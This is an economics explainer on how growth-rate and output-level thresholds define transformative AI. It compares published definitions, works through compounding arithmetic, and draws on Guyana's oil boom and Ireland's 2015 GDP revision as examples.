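# Growth-Rate and Output-Level Thresholds for Defining Transformative AI

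## What separates a change in growth from a change in level?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as deeply as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers define it by its effects rather than its design, and those effects are often economic. AI might make the economy grow faster year after year, or it might make the economy much larger once, after which growth returns to its old pace. A growth-rate criterion requires faster growth, while a level criterion requires a larger economy. A few concepts from growth economics, the study of why economies expand over decades, help explain how the same future can meet one criterion and fail the other.

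### Output, productivity and the baseline path

Output is the inflation-adjusted value of everything an economy produces in a year. Statisticians measure it as gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product (GWP) for the world. Consumption is the part of output that people use that year. The rest is investment in machines, buildings and other capital that will help produce output later. Output can rise for a while without consumption rising, as when a country puts a growing share of its output into data centers.

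The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises from one year to the next. It can refer to total output or output per person, and the two rates differ by roughly the population growth rate. The figures below are per person unless stated otherwise.

Output rises when an economy uses more inputs, and also when it gets more out of the inputs it has. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined. A common way of writing this is

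Y = A · K^β · L^(1−β)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, β is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and A is TFP. Nobody observes A directly, so economists calculate it as a remainder. Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, quotes figures for the United States between 1909 and 1957: output grew by 2.9 percent a year, hours worked by 1.3 percent and capital by 2.4 percent. Labor received about three quarters of income. Weighted by those shares, the growth of inputs accounts for about 1.6 percentage points of the 2.9, and the remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth. Economists often treat TFP as a measure of technology, although the remainder also takes in better management, better laws and errors in the data.

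Any statement about the effect of AI compares two economies, only one of which will exist: an economy with the AI in question, and a baseline path that output would have followed without it. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, report all their results as gaps between the two. The usual baseline is growth of 2 percent a year, because average income in the United States has grown at about that rate for 150 years. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that growth did not speed up in that time, even though electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived.

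Jones also raises the possibility that those inventions kept growth from slowing. If so, growth without AI might slow to below 2 percent, and AI that only held growth at 2 percent would raise output further above the no-AI baseline every year without any visible change in the growth rate. The examples below assume instead that the baseline grows at 2 percent throughout.

### Steady growth as a straight line

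At a constant growth rate g, output after t years is

Y(t) = Y(0) · (1 + g)^t

Small differences in g compound into large differences in income. Lucas's rule of thumb for the number of years income takes to double is 69 divided by the growth rate in percent, or about 35 years at 2 percent. Between 1960 and 1980, income per person grew by 1.4 percent a year in India and 7.0 percent in South Korea. At those rates, income would double every 50 years in India and every 10 in South Korea, so after half a century an Indian would be twice as well off as his grandfather and a Korean 32 times as well off.

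On an ordinary chart, steady growth is a curve that bends upward ever more steeply, so that the most recent years always look like a takeoff. A logarithmic chart (or ratio scale) removes this illusion. Equal distances on its vertical axis stand for equal multiples. Jones's chart of American income per person since about 1880 has marks at 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 dollars, all the same distance apart. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives

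log Y(t) = log Y(0) + t · log(1 + g)

which is a straight line whose slope depends only on the growth rate. Actual American income wanders around such a line, with a slope of 2 percent a year.

Something that multiplies output by m at every date has a level effect. It raises the logarithm of output by log m everywhere, so the line shifts up, parallel to its old course. Something that raises g has a growth effect. The line becomes steeper, and its distance from the old line widens for as long as the new rate lasts. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, give the Industrial Revolution as an example of a growth effect, because it raised global growth from near zero to over 2 percent a year. They also survey models in which AI lowers growth and models in which AI makes growth accelerate without limit, so that the line on a logarithmic chart keeps curving upward.

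### Lucas on growth effects and level effects

Lucas distinguished growth effects from level effects using a balanced growth path, along which output, capital and consumption each grow at a constant rate. A growth effect changes the growth rate along the path, while a level effect raises or lowers the path without changing that rate.

Lucas's main example is saving. A country that saves more grows faster for a time, because saving buys more machines per worker. But each further machine adds less output than the one before, so the boost fades. In the model Lucas uses, which goes back to the economist Robert Solow, long-run growth per person equals TFP growth divided by labor's share of income. The saving rate is not in that formula, so saving more makes a country richer but does not raise its long-run growth rate.

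With labor's share at three quarters, doubling the net saving rate from 10 to 20 percent of output eventually raises output per person by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26 percent. Consumption rises by only about 12 percent because a larger share of output is invested. Growth then returns to its original rate.

A level effect looks like faster growth while it is under way, because output can only reach a higher path by growing faster than the old one. This can take a long time. With Lucas's figures for the United States, half of the gap between an economy and its balanced path closes in about eleven years. Lucas also considers an inefficiency that costs a country 5 percent of its output, which he calls enormous. If the country removes it over ten years, growth is half a percentage point higher during those years and then returns to its earlier rate.

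Estimates for AI can have the same shape. Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread adoption could raise global GDP by 7 percent over a decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts this estimate into an annual path, in which growth is 0.68 percentage points higher for ten years and returns to its historical trend of 2.07 percent from 2036.

Forecasts can also combine the two effects. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) splits one forecast into a one-time gain of 18 percent over ten years, from making cognitive workers more productive at their present tasks, and a lasting extra point of growth, from faster innovation. Over the decade, the one-time gain adds about 1.7 points a year, more than the lasting part does. Someone watching the growth rate in year five could not separate the two. If the extra point of growth starts immediately, it takes until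 around year 17 to add more to the size of the economy than the one-time gain.

Whether a change affects growth or only the level also depends on the model. Lucas complained that two surveys of poor countries treated removing trade barriers as a source of rapid growth, when in the theory it has only a level effect. Yet he accepted the surveys' facts and called the link between trade policy and growth a real paradox for the theory. Korinek and colleagues use a semi-endogenous growth model, in which ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances. In that model, a one-time increase in research effort raises the long-run stock of ideas but not its long-run growth rate. In a model where ideas do not get harder to find, the same increase raises growth permanently.

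### Two paths compared

Suppose baseline output per person starts at 1 and grows at 2 percent a year. On path A, AI raises output to ten times the baseline within ten years, which takes growth of about 28 percent a year, and growth then returns to 2 percent. On path B, AI immediately and permanently raises growth to 4 percent.

| Year | Baseline | Path A | Path B | A as a multiple of baseline | B as a multiple of baseline |
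|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 1.5 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 26.9 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| 119 | 10.6 | 105.5 | 106.4 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 150 | 19.5 | 195.0 | 358.9 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

Path A shows a level effect, and path B shows a growth effect. On a logarithmic chart, A rises steeply for ten years and then runs parallel to the baseline, while B is a straight line from the same starting point with about twice the baseline's slope.

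Path B gains on the baseline by a factor of 1.04/1.02 each year, a little under 2 percent. The time it takes to stand ten times above the baseline is therefore

t = ln 10 / ln(1.04/1.02) ≈ 119 years

Since A stays at ten times the baseline, this is also the date at which B overtakes A. Until then, the average person is richer on path A than on path B. B's cumulative output since the start passes A's only around year 151. Moderate growth effects are typically this slow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, American GDP is only 25 percent larger by 2050 in a scenario with growth of 3.5 percent a year instead of 2.5 percent.

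Path B is still remarkable. Nine East Asian "miracle" economies averaged per-person growth of 4.9 percent a year between 1960 and 2000, according to *Growth Models with Exogenous Saving Rates (the Solow–Swan Model)*, but they were catching up with richer countries. The United States, which has had to develop much of its new technology itself, has averaged 2 percent.

Growth rates in year 30 would not show that AI has enlarged the economy far more on path A than on path B. On path A, the economy is growing at 2 percent, the same rate as without AI, but is ten times as large as it would have been. On path B, growth has doubled to 4 percent, and the economy is about 1.8 times its baseline size.

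The words "for good" in the description of path B are an idealization. Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules out exponential growth forever, so in practice the relevant paths only resemble it until land, energy or something else runs short. Suppose that happens on path B in year 119 and growth drops back to 2 percent. B and A are the same path from then on, and the apparent growth effect is a tenfold level effect that took 119 years instead of ten. A growth effect is therefore "lasting" only relative to some horizon, and anyone who applies a growth-rate criterion has to choose one.

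### Elasticity of substitution

Whether AI changes the growth rate of output or its level depends a good deal on how easily the things AI makes abundant can replace the things that stay scarce. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one input falls by 1 percent relative to another, buyers use σ percent more of it relative to the other.

In an example from Trammell and Korinek, every bicycle takes one frame and two wheels. A workshop with 100 frames and 200 wheels can build 100 bicycles, and it can still build only 100 if it gets another 2,000 wheels. Wheels cannot replace a frame however cheap they become, so σ is zero. At the opposite extreme, the inputs are interchangeable, buyers take the cheaper one, and σ is infinite.

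Most of the economy lies somewhere in between, and the gains from improving only some tasks have a ceiling if σ is below 1 but not if it is 1 or higher. If output depends equally on two groups of tasks and AI improves only one, the effect on total output varies widely with σ. With σ at 0.5, a tenfold improvement in that group raises total output by a factor of 1.8, a hundredfold improvement raises it by a factor of 1.98, and no improvement can more than double it. With σ at 1, the same tenfold and hundredfold improvements raise output by factors of 3.2 and 10. With σ at 2, the factors are 4.3 and 30.

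If the first group of tasks improves by 10 percent every year, output growth settles at about 5 percent a year when σ is 1. When σ is 0.5, growth falls toward zero as output nears its ceiling, so all of that progress produces only a level effect. Essential tasks that hold back total output because they improve slowly are called weak links.

Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5 across the economy's tasks, and Jones and a co-author assume an even lower value. Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

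## Which definitions of transformative AI use growth and which use level?

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose these revolutions because he believed both had fundamentally and permanently changed the nature of civilization. Many later authors start from this definition, which mentions neither growth nor level. Readers who think of the Industrial Revolution as the time when growth sped up will read the definition as a growth-rate criterion, while those who think of it as the time when people became many times richer will read the definition as a level criterion.

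Open Philanthropy later published a clarification because most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something much smaller, such as the "4th industrial revolution" of business writing. The clarification includes a chart of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, which changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Open Philanthropy sets no threshold for any of the six measures. It also distinguishes when a transformation becomes inevitable from when its effects appear. The effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been all but certain by 1810, although most of them came later. On that view, AI could be transformative decades before it changes GDP much, a possibility that any criterion based on measured output rules out.

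### Tests of what AI can do

Karnofsky knew that his definition left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed one, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- It could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of all wages, unaided and at about the cost of human workers.
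- It could itself be the main driver of the transition, for instance as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

Only the test of jobs and wages includes a number, which measures what AI can do rather than the size or growth of the economy. An AI system that costs as much as the worker it replaces saves an employer very little. Output rises substantially only if companies can add many more such systems than there were workers, or if the displaced workers produce something else. Karnofsky thought that AI with such broad abilities would probably be enough for a major economic transformation, but wrote that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

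In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four existing definitions, including Karnofsky's, and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One referred to economically useful work, and they objected that it was unclear what counts as such work.

Tests based on a share of human tasks have a further difficulty, which is that the list of tasks changes as machines take them over. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) raises this objection to the investor Vinod Khosla's test of whether AI can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. Machines have probably already automated more than 80 percent of what people did for work in 1800. Karnofsky's version partly avoids this difficulty because it fixes the list at the jobs of 2016.

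Economists also use descriptions of ability as a starting assumption. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked contributors to a 2025 conference to suppose that a "country of geniuses in a data center" exists and to work out what follows. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. This kind of definition leaves the effect on growth as a question for research, whereas a growth-rate criterion makes faster growth part of what "transformative" means.

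### Thresholds for the growth of output

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that drives gross world product to grow at about 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Her colleague Tom Davidson quotes this definition in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) and argues that if economists had strong reasons to expect growth of about 3 percent a year until 2100, those reasons would also rule out transformative AI before then. This follows from Cotra's definition but not from Karnofsky's, which AI might meet without changing the growth rate.

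Davidson's threshold of 30 percent annual growth in gross world product (GWP) defines explosive growth rather than transformative AI, although later discussions often treat the two as the same. The threshold applies to total output, so it is "tenfold" relative to world growth of about 3 percent, not to the baseline path's 2 percent growth in output per person.

How long growth has to stay at 30 percent is less clear. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), a shorter account for general readers, Davidson describes growth of 30 percent each year, with the world economy doubling every two to three years. He illustrates this by imagining past changes at ten times the speed. Electrification, which took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. The spread of mobile phones, from the first commercial model in 1983 to about 3.5 billion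 smartphone users in 2021, would have taken four. A single year of rapid growth would not produce changes like these. But the definition in the full report only requires growth above 30 percent a year to occur by 2100, which a single year could satisfy.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, remove this ambiguity by defining explosive growth as GWP in some year exceeding 130 percent of its maximum over all previous years. As long as the economy grows every year, that maximum is last year's output, so the rule is the same as annual growth above 30 percent.

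The difference appears after a crash. Suppose a disaster cuts GWP from 100 to 70, and the next year it recovers to 95. That is 36 percent growth, although the world is still poorer than before the disaster. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's rule, GWP would have to pass 130, so the recovery does not count. They also specify that output must be measured by statistical agencies that work at least as well as those in today's rich countries, and must include new products.

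Their rule needs only one qualifying year, and growth can return to its old rate right afterwards. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this. One of their three arguments for explosive growth is that rapid automation could cause a large but possibly temporary surge in output. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the paper by Epoch AI, the research organization where both worked, describes the same possibility. Even if some tasks still need people, automating many others in less than ten years could produce a short-term surge that qualifies. A level effect can therefore meet this growth-rate criterion if it is large and arrives quickly.

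The 30 percent figure has remained in use. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) describe a debate between economists who expect AI to raise American GDP by less than 2 percent over ten years and others who think world growth could exceed 30 percent a year. But authors have also used "transformative" for much smaller effects. Trammell and Korinek cite a report from the consulting firm Accenture in which a "transformative effect on growth" means a doubling of growth rates in developed countries up to 2035.

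### Forecasting questions and how long growth must last

Forecasting platforms have to settle their questions on published figures, so they state exactly what would count. Several questions set a threshold that a single year can meet. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) is about whether world GDP will grow at least 30 percent in any one of the fifteen years after human-level AI. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet that gross world product (GWP) will not exceed 130 percent of its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043, and Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet that real gross world product* collects forecasts on the bet. *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, on the prediction market Manifold, has a growth rate in its title but is settled by comparing one year's GWP with the highest of any earlier year.

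Other questions use a longer period. One Metaculus question is whether world output will double within four years, which would require growth to average 19 percent a year. Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) requires fast growth over a decade.

A one-time jump in output can meet a growth threshold even when growth is measured over a longer period. If the world economy would otherwise grow at 3 percent a year, output rises by a factor of 1.34 in ten years. At 6 percent, the factor is 1.79. A one-time gain of about a third, spread over the decade, makes up the difference, even if growth then returns to 3 percent for good. Doubling within four years takes a larger one-time gain, of about 78 percent over the baseline. Neither path requires 30 percent growth in any single year. A low threshold over ten years can therefore be easier to meet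 than a high one over a single year.

These Metaculus questions show how a criterion becomes testable once someone fixes the quantity to measure, the threshold and the time period. Metaculus does not present them as definitions of transformative AI.

### A threshold for productivity growth

In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal doubted that any one economic indicator would have a sharp boundary at which AI becomes transformative. They recommended watching many indicators together, including productivity, wages, interest rates and the emergence of new industries. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), however, the later version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, defines transformative AI as AI that raises TFP growth to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. The increase could come from radically new goods and production processes, from an abundance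 of cognitive labor, or from new kinds of economic organization.

This threshold is much lower than 30 percent growth. Three to five times the 1.3 percent a year in Lucas's American figures is 3.9 to 6.5 percent. In Lucas's model, with labor's share still at three quarters, income per person would then grow by about 5 to 9 percent a year. No large economy at the technological frontier has grown that fast for long. Still, the world economy would take eight years or more to double, compared with two to three years under explosive growth.

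The two thresholds also measure different things, so an economy could pass the higher one and fail the lower. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a model in which output grows by more than 30 percent a year while TFP stays constant. All the growth comes from adding AI workers, which companies can build cheaply. If statisticians didn't count the AI workers as inputs, their contribution would appear as TFP growth, because TFP growth is the part of output growth that the counted inputs don't explain.

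A threshold for TFP growth most naturally describes a lasting change, because a one-time improvement in productivity could meet it only while productivity was still rising.

### Trammell and Korinek's changing definition

Trammell and Korinek's survey of growth models is the clearest case of a classification that includes both growth effects and level effects. The version of 2020, which they updated in February 2023, ends with a table of "transformative scenarios". Symbols in the table show what AI does to output in the long run:

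| Symbol | Long-run effect of AI on output |
|---|---|
| = | No change in the level or the growth rate |
| + or − | A higher or lower path, with the growth rate unchanged |
| ++ or −− | A lasting rise or fall in the growth rate |
| I | The growth rate itself keeps rising without limit |
| II | Growth accelerates so fast that output becomes infinite at a finite date |

The last two are growth explosions, which, like endless exponential growth, can describe an economy only until it runs into physical limits.

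Of the 25 scenarios in the table, 20 involve a lasting rise in growth or an explosion. Only one has a plus sign for output. In that scenario, machines can replace workers in making final goods, but building the machines still requires human labor, so output moves to a higher path without growing faster in the long run. Trammell and Korinek give the example of an economy whose output would level off with or without AI, but at a higher level with it.

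Including this scenario does not amount to a level criterion, because the table would give the same plus sign to a 1 percent gain and a tenfold gain. In two of the table's scenarios, AI changes workers' income but leaves long-run output unchanged. In one of these, robots can replace people perfectly but land is scarce and essential, and wages fall toward zero. The survey covers wages and labor's share of income as well as output, and a drastic change in any of them could qualify a scenario for inclusion.

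In October 2023, Trammell and Korinek defined "transformative" more precisely, using two regularities. Growth in output per person and labor's share of income have both been roughly constant in industrialized countries for two centuries, and AI is transformative in the sense that it may break one or both of these patterns. The robots-and-land scenario still qualifies because labor's share collapses. A one-time jump in output is harder to classify because growth has been constant only as an average over long periods. If output per person rises to ten times its trend level within a decade and then grows at 2 percent again, growth averages 4.4 percent over the century that includes the jump. Over any later century it averages 2 percent, and the regularity appears intact.

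The September 2025 revision defines transformative AI by its role in production rather than by its results. Trammell and Korinek now call AI transformative if it makes capital a close enough substitute for labor "to drive growth on its own". At present, machines need workers, so each machine added without more workers raises output by less than the one before. Once machines can also do the workers' part, an economy can grow by building more machines, including machines that build machines. Trammell and Korinek write that, under almost any standard assumptions, growth then accelerates radically and labor's share of income falls. The scenario with the plus sign would no longer qualify, because machines that need human labor to build them cannot drive growth alone.

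The 2025 definition does not require the acceleration to be permanent, however. Trammell and Korinek discuss an essential resource in fixed supply, which would eventually hold back output even under transformative AI. They do not expect such a limit to bind in the foreseeable future, but their treatment of it means that AI can meet the definition even if its eventual result is a level effect, in which output rises enormously and then stops growing. A jump in output of any size fails the definition if the economy still depends on human labor to grow.

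The survey appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. In the abstract listed at the National Bureau of Economic Research, as in the 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek start from AI that automates essentially all work and treat dramatically faster growth as the result.

### Level criteria with a number

Explicit level criteria are rare, and none of the definitions above requires GDP or consumption to reach a set multiple of the baseline path. The closest to a monetary threshold is a test from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe as whether an AI system can turn $10,000 into $1 million within a set time. This test requires a hundredfold increase in one system's funds, not in the economy's output. An AI trader could pass it by profiting from other traders' losses, without adding anything to GDP.

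Researchers do use levels to report results. For instance, Korinek and colleagues measure the effects of AI as gaps from the baseline path in three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme. The scenarios illustrate their model rather than define transformative AI.

Level definitions may be scarce partly for practical reasons. Statistical agencies publish growth rates every year, and anyone can compare this year's output with the highest earlier figure, but nobody can look up what output would have been without AI. A level criterion also needs a deadline, because without one almost any lasting increase in growth would eventually meet it. In the comparison of paths A and B, two extra percentage points of growth led to ten times the baseline after 119 years.

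### The criteria side by side

In the table, a one-time jump means an upward level effect.

| Who | Quantity | Figure | Could a one-time jump satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, main definition | Significance of the transition | None | Yes, if it is as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution |
| Karnofsky, jobs and wages | Tasks AI can perform at about human cost | Most full-time jobs or over 50% of world wages | Output plays no part |
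| Cotra, as quoted by Davidson | GWP growth | About 20–30% a year | Only during the jump, if it is fast enough |
| Davidson, for explosive growth | GWP growth | 30% a year | Yes if one year is enough; not if growth must continue |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, for explosive growth | GWP relative to its previous maximum | Above 130% | Yes, in a single year |
| Metaculus, ten-year question | Average GWP growth over ten years | Above 6% a year | Yes, with a gain of about a third within the decade |
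| Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, as reported by Wladawsky-Berger | TFP growth | At least 3–5 times the historical average | Only during the jump; not if the increase must last |
| Trammell and Korinek, 2020 version | Long-run output, wages and labor's share | None | Yes, with a plus sign |
| Trammell and Korinek, October 2023 | Constancy of growth and of labor's share | A break in either | Depends on the averaging period, unless labor's share also changes |
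| Trammell and Korinek, 2025 revision | Ability of capital to replace labor | Enough to drive growth alone | Only if capital drove the jump without needing more labor |
| Suleyman, as described by Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Money made by one AI system | $10,000 to $1 million | Output plays no part |

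## When does a jump in output register as explosive growth?

A growth rate is the ratio of two output levels, minus 1, so we can use simple arithmetic to find how large and fast a one-time jump must be to register as explosive growth.

### From a jump to a growth rate

Suppose AI raises output to J times the baseline path over T years. The baseline itself grows by a factor of 1.02^T in that time, so output ends at

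Y(T) = Y(0) · 1.02^T · J

The average growth rate g is the constant rate that leads from Y(0) to Y(T), which means that (1 + g)^T = 1.02^T · J. Taking the T-th root of both sides gives

g = 1.02 · J^(1/T) − 1

A tenfold jump over eight years multiplies output by an average of about 1.334 a year, the eighth root of 10. Multiplying by 1.02 gives 1.360, or growth of 36 percent a year. Over ten years, as on path A, growth is 28 percent a year, just short of the 30 percent threshold. The last column of the table gives ln J / ln(1.30/1.02), the longest time a jump by a factor of J can take if growth is to average 30 percent.

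| Output relative to baseline | Over 5 years | Over 8 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years | Longest time at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 17% | 11% | 9% | 6% | 3% | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 62% | 36% | 28% | 14% | 7% | 9.5 years |
| 100 times | 156% | 81% | 62% | 28% | 12% | 19.0 years |

To average 30 percent growth a year, a hundredfold jump in output can take only twice as long as a tenfold jump, even though it leaves the economy ten times as large.

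Using the 3 percent growth rate of total world output as the baseline makes little difference. A tenfold jump over ten years would then require growth of 29.7 percent a year, and the longest a tenfold jump could take and still count as explosive growth would be 9.9 years instead of 9.5.

The growth rates in the table are averages, but growth during a jump would probably be uneven, because new technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. For example, a tenfold jump over 20 years has average growth of 14 percent. Suppose output rises by a factor of 3.2 relative to the baseline in the four fastest years and by another factor of 3.2 over the other sixteen. Growth is then 36 percent in the fastest years and just under 10 percent in the rest. This path meets a criterion that requires 30 percent growth in a single year but fails one that requires average growth of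 30 percent over the 20 years.

### From a growth rate to a jump

The same formula, solved for J, gives the jump that results from growing at rate g for T years:

J = ((1 + g) / 1.02)^T

At 30 percent growth, output reaches 1.27 times the baseline after one year, 2.1 times after three, 3.4 times after five and 11 times after ten. So a one-time gain of 27 percent is enough to meet a criterion that requires 30 percent growth for only one year.

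A definition can also require fast growth to persist. Ten consecutive years of 30 percent growth amount to an elevenfold rise in output over the baseline, so a growth-rate criterion that must be met for many years also sets a high threshold for the level of output.

Growth below 30 percent can also produce a very large economy. At 20 percent, the lower end of Cotra's definition, output grows tenfold in about 13 years, compared with about 116 years on the baseline path without AI. After about 14 years, output is ten times what it would be by then on the baseline path.

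### Guyana's oil boom

Guyana, a South American country of about 800,000 people, began producing oil at the end of 2019. The output figures below are in 2012 prices and come from the finance minister's *Budget Speech 2026* (Singh, 2026).

| Year | Output (billion Guyana dollars) | Growth | Growth outside oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,044 | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| 2020 | 1,498 | 43.5% | −7.3% |
| 2021 | 1,799 | 20.1% | 4.6% |
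| 2022 | 2,938 | 63.3% | 11.5% |
| 2023 | 3,930 | 33.8% | 12.3% |
| 2024 | 5,653 | 43.8% | 13.7% |
| 2025 | 6,746 | 19.3% | 14.3% |

Guyana's growth passed 30 percent in four of the six years after 2019 and averaged about 36 percent, compared with 3.3 percent from 2012 to 2019. Output in 2025 was about 5.3 times what it would have been if the earlier trend had continued. The exact figure for 2025 is uncertain because the World Bank's April 2026 outlook, *Guyana*, estimates 2025 growth at 15.4 percent rather than 19.3 percent.

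Oil and its support services account for about 90 percent of the increase in output since 2019. The rest of the economy, helped by government spending of oil money, grew by 58 percent, or 7.9 percent a year, which is fast but far from explosive.

Guyana pumps its oil from floating production vessels. Each new vessel raises output, but it adds nothing further to growth once it runs at capacity. Several years of very fast growth can therefore be a series of one-time increases in output, and growth slows when new vessels stop arriving. The World Bank expects two more vessels in 2027 and forecasts growth above 20 percent in both 2027 and 2028. It puts oil and gas reserves at more than 11 billion barrels. Eleven billion barrels would last about 23 years at the 1.3 million barrels a day that the vessels will then be able to produce.

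The dates of these arrivals also affect whether growth passes a threshold. One vessel began production in August 2025. According to Kaieteur News' *Pres. Ali touts 33.3% half-year growth* (2026), Guyana's growth was 7.5 percent in the first half of 2025 and 33.3 percent in the first half of 2026, while the government forecasts 20.8 percent for the whole of 2026. The vessel's starting date probably explains much of the difference, because of these periods, only the first half of 2026 compares a full six months with the vessel to six months without it. Guyana passes the 30 percent threshold for the half-year but would miss it for the full year if the government's forecast is correct.

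The growth reflects a real increase in what Guyana can afford. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) report *Guyana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) notes that the country reached high-income status in 2023 and that the government is using oil revenue for infrastructure, cash payments and free university education. But the growth comes mainly from oil, which is finite. The IMF expects growth outside oil to average 6¾ percent over the medium term, about three percentage points above its average in the decade before oil. That increase is a better sign that growth will stay higher than the 63 percent growth in 2022, although it might also fade once oil revenue declines.

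### Ireland's relocated companies

In July 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office announced that the country's GDP had grown by 26.3 percent in 2015. The earlier estimate had been 7.8 percent, according to RTÉ (2016). Trading Economics' *Full Year GDP Growth* shows a later revision down to 24.6 percent.

Most of the increase came from multinational companies that had moved assets to Ireland, largely because of its low corporate taxes. The OECD's *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016) explains how moving intellectual property, such as a patent, raises GDP. An Irish subsidiary that owns the blueprints for a product can pay a factory abroad to make it. When the subsidiary sells the product, the value the blueprints add counts as Irish output, even if no one in Ireland worked on the product.

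Ireland's growth of 26.3 percent in one year corresponds to a jump of 24 percent over a 2 percent baseline. This came within a few percentage points of explosive growth, mostly through changes in what companies owned and where. Net national income, which excludes depreciation and profits owed to foreign owners, rose by only 6.4 percent, while GDP rose by 32.4 percent before adjustment for inflation. Household disposable income grew by 4.6 percent after inflation, and RTÉ reported that the changes had not led to a significant increase in employment.

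AJOT's *Ireland's economy grows 26% as U.S. companies chase lower taxes* quotes Michael Connolly of Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) as telling reporters, "A level shift has occurred." In the first quarter of 2016, annual growth was only 2.3 percent. The CSO defended its figures as correct under international rules but advised people to look at consumption, employment and retail sales as well. It now also publishes a modified national income that excludes much of the effect of globalization. In 2025, the CSO put this measure at €334.0 billion and GDP at €602.4 billion.

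Even a growth figure based on good statistics may therefore not reflect a transformation. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition excludes cases like Ireland's because it uses world output.

### Why the world is harder to move

When companies move intellectual property to Ireland, the sales it generates count toward Irish GDP instead of another country's. This doesn't change world output, so relocation can't produce explosive growth worldwide.

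Guyana's oil adds to world output, but the country's economy is tiny, with a GDP of 26.4 billion US dollars in 2025. World growth was 3.3 percent in both 2024 and 2025, according to Singh, although Guyana's economy grew by 44 percent in 2024 and 19 percent in 2025.

Guyana also relied on other countries in ways the world as a whole cannot. It imported US$5.8 billion worth of capital goods in 2025, more than a fifth of its GDP, including a finished production vessel. It exported almost all its oil, and its sales were too small a part of the world market to push the price down much. The world has to build all its own equipment and find buyers for everything it produces.

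Even a jump in a very large country might not make world growth explosive. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output raises its output to ten times the baseline over eight years, growing 36 percent a year, while all other countries keep growing at 2 percent. World growth starts at 10.5 percent and rises as the country's share of world output grows, but reaches only 26 percent in the eighth year. World output ends at 3.25 times the baseline with no year of explosive growth. If other countries then make the same jump at different times, world output eventually reaches ten times the baseline, but the growth is spread over a longer period than if all countries had jumped together.

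### Speed of adoption

For a jump of a given size, whether the two criteria agree depends on how quickly companies and countries adopt AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think that if automation raised world output a hundredfold, it would probably cause explosive growth unless the increase took much longer than a decade. By the formula above, the limit is 19 years if growth is steady. They concede that long delays are possible and that output could rise by the full amount without growth ever becoming explosive.

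Suppose a level criterion requires ten times baseline output, and a growth-rate criterion requires growth of at least 30 percent in at least one year. If AI raises output tenfold within eight years, it meets both. If the same rise takes 20 years at an even pace, AI meets only the level criterion, even though output ends up just as high. Less powerful AI can meet only the growth-rate criterion if it is adopted quickly. A one-time gain of 30 percent within a single year is enough, but it leaves output far below ten times the baseline.

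## Can AI raise output greatly without a lasting rise in growth?

In theory, it can. If AI takes over most of the work in an economy but a few essential tasks still need people, output can rise many times over and then grow no faster than before, or even more slowly. The size of the rise depends on how much of the economy AI takes over, the elasticity of substitution σ, and what the displaced workers do next. Economists using nearly the same model have calculated gains from 2 percent to a hundredfold.

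### A hundredfold gain

Models of automation often treat production as a long list of tasks, all of them necessary. In the version that Erdil and Besiroglu use, output is a special kind of average over the tasks:

Y = A · (average of x_i^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here x_i is the input to task i, such as workers, machines or computing power, and A is productivity. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so a task with very little input limits output however much input the other tasks have.

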